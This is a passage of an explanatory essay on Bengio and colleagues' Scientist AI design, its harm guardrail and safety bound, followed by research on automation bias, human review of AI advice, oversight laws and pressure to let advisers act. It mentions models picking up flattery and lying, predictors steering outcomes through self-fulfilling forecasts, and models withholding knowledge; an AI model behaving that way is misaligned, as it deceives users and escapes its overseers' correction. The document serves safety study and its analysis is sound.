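An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, flattering each other and lying. Bengio and colleagues think the model may pick up these habits. They would therefore start by having an automated process sort every record in the training data into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven result. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the dataset would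 contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, but it would not contain the claim itself as a fact.

The Predictor treats the truth of a claim as a latent variable, which it never observes and has to estimate. Whenever the data contain "A wrote X", training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other hidden facts that might explain why A wrote X, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Users can then ask for the probability that X is true, instead of the probability that somebody would say it.

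The target for these estimates is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a prior and updating it on all the data by the rules of probability. In symbols, the posterior is Pₙ = P₀( · | Dₙ), where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. Suppose that a franchise brochure says nine out of ten new cafés survive for two years. The Predictor's prior probability for this claim is 20 per cent, and it estimates that such a brochure would print the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The posterior is then

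(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28 per cent

The brochure's enthusiasm is evidence about the brochure. If the claim came instead from a trade register with a 0.05 probability of printing it if it were false, the posterior would be about 83 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because only the prior and the data determine it, but it can still be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad. They state what the sorting process must do but give no algorithm for it. Their claims about accuracy also assume enough data and computing power, and real systems can only approximate the posterior.

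### Training without consequences

Under Bengio and colleagues' rule for consequence-invariant training, nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the system may favour a Predictor because of the actual, expected or desired effects of its answers. The newspaper editor who kept whichever version of the AI had scored better on live bank forecasts would break this rule, even if the training had used only old records.

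The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Its world model treats each released answer as an intervention that changes the future but not the past, so a user can ask what would happen if the system announced a 90 per cent risk of a bank run. Training rewards the Predictor for matching the posterior probability on such questions, never for making the outcome happen.

The rule can also be stated mathematically, using swaps between possible futures that leave the past unchanged and are equally likely under the prior. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap, it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line, and any forecast from 25 to 75 per cent for a step to the right is self-fulfilling, so accuracy does not determine which one the Predictor gives. A fully consequence-invariant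 Predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, so if it gives 70 per cent for a step to the right from position 3, it must give 30 per cent from position −3. It cannot drive the marker to position 5 from everywhere, because that would mean pushing it right from both 3 and −3. It could still drive the marker to 0, because pushing inwards from each side is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

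Each training run uses a fixed dataset, but the next run's dataset may include records of what happened after the previous Predictor answered. No run rewards steering, but earlier forecasts can still influence the outcomes in those records, as they did when the newspaper's forecasts settled at 90 per cent. The Predictor's model of its own released answers is supposed to separate their effects from everything else. How well it does so will depend on whether the data contain enough evidence about those effects.

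### A guardrail for harmful answers

An honest Predictor will answer a poisoner's questions truthfully, so Bengio and colleagues surround it with a scaffold, ordinary program code that filters its answers. The designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if people receive the answer and if they don't. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, the system returns "noprediction".

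LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the chance at 55 per cent, and the chance that revealing this would lead to harm at 30 per cent. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.75, and the system would withhold the answer at any reasonable threshold.

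The way designers measure risk also affects which answers the system withholds in less extreme cases. If they set α at 0.69, the system withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. An answer that raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent increases the log-odds by 1.10, so the system withholds it. The system releases an answer that raises the risk from 30 to 40 per cent, because the log-odds increase by only 0.44, even though this adds fifty times as many percentage points of risk. There are reasons to prefer either log-odds or percentage points, but choosing between them requires a judgement about which risks matter.

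Small risks can also accumulate. If α is 0.1 and each of 50 answers adds 0.09 to the log-odds, every answer passes. If the increases simply add up, the risk rises from 0.1 per cent to about 8.3 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole period of use. They say that anyone deploying such a system would have to establish how the individual risks combine.

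The guardrail is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That is usually true for a question about toxins, but people could die if a flood service withheld its forecast. The paper says that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Training might produce a bad Predictor by accident, even if nothing rewards it for being bad. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole period of use. They group all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. The main theorem states that at every step of training

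P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands, which is the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. For example, if one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

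The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, and the paper argues for this without proving it. It argues that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In one example, the Predictor has to approve a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 healthy users might require it to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

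Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful because a single neural network produces all 10,000 judgements. One gap in what it has learned, such as a failure to see that isolating a user from friends is harmful, could cause every error together. The share of Predictors with that gap might be nearer 1 per cent than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility in the paper's appendix, where they say that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

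The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If no training signal distinguishes dangerous Predictors from safe ones, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does measure, such as coherence. This is plausible, but the theorem has to assume it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

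The paper also has a simpler result that does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. This result still requires that a perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail would keep the risk below A_safe, and it does not protect against a dangerous Predictor that emerges before training is complete.

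The bound covers only misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, several Predictors interacting, and the safety of agents built on top of one. It also leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. If the data contain no sign that two drugs are lethal together, an honest Predictor will rate the combination as safe, and this does not count as a failure under the theorem.

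A model's answers may also not reflect everything it has learned, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on an earlier stage of the work, Bengio accepts that such a system might withhold knowledge but maintains that it would not lie. In the 2026 design, the Explainer must state its reasons in sentences that people can inspect, and training penalises reasons that are inconsistent with each other. Knowledge that the network cannot put into words would escape this check, so the paper claims only a partial solution.

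### Who writes the list of harms

The guardrail requires a statement of human values, although the Predictor's training does not. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H an "important and very difficult normative question" and do not try to answer it. Someone must still choose the numbers in their examples, which include a concentration of resources "beyond a specified threshold" and severe harm to N users.

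Suppose the hospital manager asks whether removing every patient who misses an appointment would shorten the waiting list by a third. The Predictor puts the probability at 95 per cent. If H, the list of harms, includes deaths but not untreated pain, the guardrail releases the answer because H has the same omission that the planner's score had.

Describing H in ordinary language helps when the wording is vague. If H is described as "serious harm to patients", the Predictor can consider several readings, and any reading that includes untreated pain will raise the estimated risk. This doesn't help if the list never mentions patients. The designers also can't rely on writing "anything morally wrong", because the dataset would record "torture is wrong" as something that people have said, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise convergence on moral truth. LawZero says that the Predictor can forecast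 whether an action breaks a moral principle without caring about the principle.

The scaffold again depends on values when a forecast affects its own outcome. It looks for a fixed point, which in the company example would be 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle's answer is 6. Where there are several fixed points, as with the bank, the designers must supply a rule for choosing one. Bengio and colleagues suggest preferring the one with the lowest predicted probability of H. If H includes bank runs, the rule selects the forecast of 10 per cent over those of 60 and 90. If H lists only physical injuries, the rule may not take the depositors into account.

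Setting A_safe also involves a tradeoff. A stricter limit permits less harm from any Predictor that meets it, but it also classes more Predictors as dangerous, which may increase R_shell and so weaken the guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that relying on a definition of harm, H, brings back the problem of incomplete objectives. They agree that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they say H doesn't have to be that good because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a planner maximising an incomplete score drives the omitted attributes down. The Predictor doesn't search for harmful answers that H misses, so the danger is reduced, because a harm missing from H occurs only as often as honest answers happen to cause it.

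The reduction lasts only while nobody else searches through the plans. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 possible plans for the hospital would leave patients in pain. A manager who asks about a single plan chosen at random has a 2 per cent chance of getting one of them. If the manager asks about all 1,000 and adopts the one with the shortest predicted list, the chance may be far higher, because refusing treatment is an easy way to shorten a list. The manager and the Predictor together form a planner with an incomplete score, even though every forecast was honest and the training was consequence-invariant.

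The second part of their reply is that these choices are explicit and open to audit. A reward model learned from thousands of ratings contains its omissions in parameters that nobody can read. An auditor can read H, both thresholds and the rule for fixed points, and a patients' group could object that pain is missing. The auditor still has to notice what is missing, but correcting a written list is much easier than correcting a network. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, combined with independent verification and operational controls. An outside reviewer with a different idea of harm would be more likely than the designers to notice what the designers left out.

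### Criticism and evidence so far

The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticizes an earlier version of the proposal, from the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It argues that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if the project succeeded, and that Scientist AI would fall into the same alignment failures as agents. It also raises practical and theoretical doubts about the method, and a philosophical difficulty with an AI predicting the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper partly meets this last point by including the system's released answers in its world model. The objection about success is stronger, since the paper's guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

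Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics also suspect the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory. They fear it may come too late to matter, because leading AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more, and he told 80,000 Hours that it requires changes only to the training objective and the way developers process the data. But the paper specifies that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, so its builders could not adapt a system that someone else had already paid to train.

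Only experiments can settle the practical doubts, and the 2026 paper offers proofs and informal arguments but leaves empirical validation for later. Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. One would check whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a claim is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X". Another would retrain an ordinary language model with the new objective and the sorted data to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero intends to use to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI at scale.

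## Whether people check the advice they receive

Even when a predictor is honest and well guarded, someone has to decide what to do with its answer. Premise 4 relies on that person to reject harmful advice, which happened with probability p in the piano example. Researchers have measured something close to p by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they catch it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the drug a program suggests although the patient's notes mention an allergy to it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, if the program usually warns about allergies, a doctor who sees no warning may not open the notes. An incomplete objective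 can lead to both errors, as when the hospital planner recommended a harmful plan and gave no warning about the patients' pain.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the early experiments on both errors. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. It attributes the bias largely to people paying less attention to a machine they expect to work.

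### Why people stop checking

Workload is one cause. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about an automated task when they have manual tasks to do at the same time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined time pressure in an experiment. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, and then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates were less accurate under time pressure. These are descriptive figures from a small sample, so the difference is only suggestive.

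A good record also discourages checking. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each recommendation and catches every mistake. The reviewer will find a mistake every 100 minutes if one recommendation in 20 is wrong, but only about every 83 hours if one in 1,000 is. Checking less then makes sense if the record is a good guide to the next case, but with an incomplete objective it may not be. A planner can do well for years on cases where the omitted consideration doesn't matter, and the reviewer may have stopped checking by the time it does.

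Reviewers may also have more to fear from overriding advice than from following it. Let q be the probability that the advice is wrong. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice, and O the blame for overriding advice that was right. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will override only if

qF > (1 − q)O, which means q > O / (O + F)

If an employer blames a mistaken override four times as heavily as a mistaken acceptance, the reviewer will follow the advice unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong. A nurse who is 70 per cent sure the advice is wrong will still follow it, even though she has the right values and has noticed the problem. The ratio is invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

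### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues found some of the largest effects in an experiment on mammograms, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* calls the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

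| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the gaps in the table overstate the harm of wrong suggestions, because they also include the help that right ones gave. The AI was also simulated, and its 30 per cent error rate on the later cases would be unusual for a product in use.

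In mid-2025, a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

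Assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent in the group given error-free advice and 73.3 per cent in the group given some flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. Only half the recommendations in the second group contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its reasoning scores on the flawed ones were about 28 points lower than the first group's.

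The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Physicians who saw three bad recommendations out of six also had more reason to be suspicious than those who see one a month. The protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists long shifts, reduced vigilance and diffusion of responsibility among the factors that may make people more likely to accept advice uncritically. A 75-minute exercise with invented patients reproduces few of these conditions, so the effect could be larger in a hospital, but it could also be smaller because real patients give doctors a stronger reason to check.

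Other research suggests that stakes and expertise do matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three other studies also tested experts on such tasks and found bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

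*Stuck on Suggestions* also tested experts, and reports an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in 38. The 7 per cent rate is 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. The rate would be higher as a share of the occasions when an expert was right and the AI was wrong, so it doesn't mean that p was 93 per cent.

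### Loss of skill

People who rely on advice may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The system was then on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall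 of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) considers this gap important and suspects that the two groups of patients still differed in ways the adjustment missed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

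*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with the AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The improvement that remained after the AI's removal was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

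The two results can both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and end once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing their skill. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

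A temporary loss would still be a problem for advice-only AI, because reviewers need their skill while the adviser is in use. The loss could also make the adviser look better than it is, by lowering the unaided performance it is compared with. During the same three months, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, which is higher than their 22.4 per cent without it but lower than their 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had already been using AI.

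### When advice becomes the decision

If a reviewer accepts nearly all the advice, the selection criterion in effect makes the decisions. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, p the probability that the reviewer rejects a wrong one, and r the probability that the reviewer rejects a right one. The share accepted is then

1 − wp − (1 − w)r

Suppose 2 per cent of a planner's recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer catches a fifth of those and never rejects a good one. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the reviewer accepts 9,960, including 160 of the 200 that are wrong. An agent with the same objective, acting without review, would carry out all 200. Human approval therefore prevents 40 mistakes, and the planner determines what happens in 99.6 per cent of cases.

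A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that checking has failed, since a perfect reviewer of the same planner would accept 98 per cent of its recommendations. To measure how well people check, somebody has to know which recommendations were wrong, and few organisations do. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial where this was known. Pathologists made lung diagnoses with and without a real AI system, whose mistakes were not planted for the trial. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with it. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of these and the same wrong answer as the AI in 93, so p was about 22 per cent.

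Of the 93 shared mistakes, 81 were on cases that the pathologists also got wrong without AI, and 12 were on cases they had got right without it. Since the pathologists got those 81 wrong without AI, at most 39 of the 120 readings can have been right without it. So when a pathologist could diagnose the case alone and the AI was wrong, the pathologist ended up with the AI's wrong answer at least 31 per cent of the time (12 of 39).

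### When people reject good advice

In the same trial, the pathologists more often made the opposite mistake of not following correct advice. The published counts imply that they gave a wrong diagnosis in 366 readings where the AI's prediction was right, which makes r about 7 per cent. In most of these readings they had also been wrong without AI, and the correct prediction didn't change their minds.

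| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Pathologists without AI | 82.8% |
| Pathologists with AI | 91.3% |
| AI predictions alone | 97.7% |

The advice helped the pathologists a great deal, but they would have made more correct diagnoses if they had always followed it. By departing from the AI's predictions, they gained 26 correct diagnoses and lost 366. Overriding the AI would be worthwhile only if accepting one of its mistakes did about 14 times as much harm as rejecting one of its correct answers. That may be true of some decisions, such as irreversible ones.

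This comparison favours the AI because its builders trained it to find the diagnosis that the trial measured. The trial didn't test whether pathologists or their colleagues would notice that a correct diagnosis was leading to a treatment the patient would refuse. A person who lowers the measured score may still protect something it leaves out. But the figures show that overrides can greatly reduce accuracy, which gives employers a reason to discourage them.

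Similar results are common. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. The combination usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better than the people, but beat both when the people were better. In the latter case, people could evidently use good advice and discard bad advice, as premise 4 requires.

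The 2024 analysis found no overall loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023, but later evidence doesn't support the idea that the problem was fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. However, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, compared with a loss of 0.23 in the 2024 analysis.

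Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include the AI working alone, and those results vary widely. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits, so some of the numbers may contain errors. Still, both analyses found that advice usually improves people's decisions and that people usually fail to get everything they could from it, even though the two cover different experiments and different kinds of AI.

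Some people ignore advice. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study of written cases in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. Telling people to be more sceptical could therefore raise r as well as p.

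### Designs that improve checking

A better design would make people doubt the advice only when it is wrong. One approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's answer and look again where the two differ. Making the diagnosis first also keeps the doctor in practice.

The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own judgement before seeing the advice, and they seldom gave up a correct one. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestion came with the image, and the advice had a far larger effect. The two experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and advice, so the order may not explain why the effect was larger. Deciding first has a clear drawback, because the person does all the work they would have done without the adviser. The lung trial suggests a second drawback, which is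 that people who hold on to their own wrong answers gain nothing from good advice.

Another approach is to show people how reliable each piece of advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians and advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, the physicians had trained in using AI, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

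That is about half the damage that wrong advice did in the first trial, though the comparison is rough because the model and the physicians were different. The physicians may have done better because they thought harder, or because they trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. If they trusted the light, their judgement is only as good as the three models behind it. Those models may catch ChatGPT's medical errors, but they are less likely to catch an omission they share with it, such as failing to ask what the patient wants.

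A system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from inaccurate ones but made clinicians miss more cases of the condition they were looking for. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission. The guardrail on LawZero's Predictor also withholds some answers, so its users would need to know not to take a withheld answer as reassurance.

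Warnings take less effort, and they seem to do some good. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students imagined they were doctors and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of cells. Those who knew about the risk of error adopted less of the AI's bias. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions can't prevent automation bias, since a warning can reduce the bias without removing it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable, and recommends teaching them early about the limits of AI and including measures of confidence in their decisions.

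Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, and when people and AI did different parts of a task. These are correlations across experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain them. Dividing the task could still help with incomplete objectives if people keep the parts that depend on values. In the hospital example, the program could forecast the length of the waiting list under each plan, and the manager, who knows about the patients' pain, could decide which plans are acceptable.

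Organisations can also plant errors in the advice and count how many their reviewers catch. Airports do something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors give reviewers something to find, so they have a reason to check even advice with a good record. They also let the organisation measure p directly. If p is about 0.8, roughly 60 planted errors are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.

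Confirming that a reviewer is very reliable takes much longer. In the piano example, p had to be 0.99 when the potential loss was 40. To be 95 per cent confident that a reviewer is at least that good, an auditor would have to plant about 300 errors and see the reviewer catch every one. The auditor would also have to stop any planted error the reviewer missed from reaching a patient. Auditors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a hospital that tests its managers with wrong dates and impossible costs won't learn whether they would notice untreated pain.

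### Laws that require a human decision

Lawmakers have adopted a version of premise 4 by requiring a person to oversee certain AI systems or to make the final decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when a system makes recommendations to people who then decide, and that they be able to disregard or reverse the output.

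These duties have not taken effect yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The trials suggest that awareness and the power to override will not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had both after 20 hours of training, but flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The training may have prevented a larger drop, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Even so, an overseer like those physicians would seem to meet most of the article's requirements and would still miss many errors. The article doesn't set a minimum for p.

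The Act goes further for some systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each has an even chance of catching a mistake and they work independently, together they will catch 75 per cent of mistakes. If the second person knows that the first has approved the match, or if both find the same resemblance convincing, the figure will be closer to 50 per cent. Automation bias affects teams too, so the benefit of a second reviewer depends on keeping the two judgements separate.

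California passed a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of such a law depends on how much a person must do for the decision to count as theirs. Suppose software that has no record of injuries recommends dismissing 50 of a warehouse's 2,000 workers because they are slow. A manager who sees only the software's figures and spends a minute on each worker can't discover that one of them is recovering from a broken wrist. A manager who has to speak to the worker first will probably find out. To catch an omission, the reviewer needs information that didn't come from the system and enough time to use it. If the law requires only a signature, the employer can comply without improving p.

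Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made a broader argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that couldn't justify letting an algorithm decide who receives a benefit can adopt the algorithm anyway by promising that an official will make the final decision. When the algorithm makes a harmful mistake, the official takes the blame for failing to catch it, and the people who built or bought the system can avoid responsibility.

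The evidence supports the first part of this argument only in a weaker form. People do catch some errors, and they do better than AI advice alone when they know more than the AI does. A human decision-maker also gives the people affected someone to appeal to, which is valuable even when p is low. The second part can hold even if oversight is somewhat useful. If lawmakers permit a system because they expect reviewers to catch 90 per cent of its mistakes, and the reviewers catch 22 per cent, nearly eight times as many mistakes get through as the lawmakers expected. Permitting the system could then do more harm than refusing it.

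Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could go ahead. The trials of wrong advice suggest that collecting such evidence is practical, since the two with physicians needed only 44 and 72 participants and six cases each. But the researchers in those trials knew the correct diagnoses. To test whether officials catch harmful recommendations about benefits or jobs, an agency would first have to decide which recommendations are harmful, and it could easily leave out of the test the same considerations it left out of the objective.

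## Why advisory systems are given authority to act

Checking advice takes time even when people do it badly, so an organisation that lets its AI act without approval can get more done. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this makes any agreement to use only advisers highly unstable, because those who break it can outcompete the rest. He argues that systems that act are worth more because they don't wait for people, and that acting also helps them learn and compute better.

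### The price of waiting for approval

Gwern argues that people seek advice for its results. A driver wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving, and an investor wants money more than a tip about which share to buy for the next few microseconds. He then applies Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which states that speeding up one step of a process achieves less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software could only double its speed.

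Suppose an adviser takes *a* minutes to produce a recommendation and a person takes *r* minutes to review it. Acting without review is then (*a* + *r*)/*a* times as fast. The table assumes a 20-minute review and an eight-hour day.

| Time to produce advice | Decisions a day with review | Decisions a day without review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19 | 96 | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 23 | 960 | 41 |

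The second adviser is ten times as fast as the first, but an office that reviews everything makes only about 22 per cent more decisions by switching to it, because each review takes as long as before. During each review, the office forgoes 4 decisions with the first adviser and 40 with the second. It could hire more reviewers, but it would need 4 to keep up with the first adviser and 40 to keep up with the second. Extra reviewers don't help if each decision depends on the result of the one before.

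Speed is worth having only if the decisions are good on average. Suppose each sound decision earns a firm £10, 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and cost it £300 each, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If the advice takes 30 seconds, acting without review earns the firm £456 an hour, while reviewing every decision earns it about £27 an hour before it pays the reviewer.

Suppose that each wrong decision also costs people outside the firm £700. With that cost included, the unreviewed system loses £1,224 an hour, while the reviewed one still gains about £23. The firm drops review because its objective, profit, leaves out the £700.

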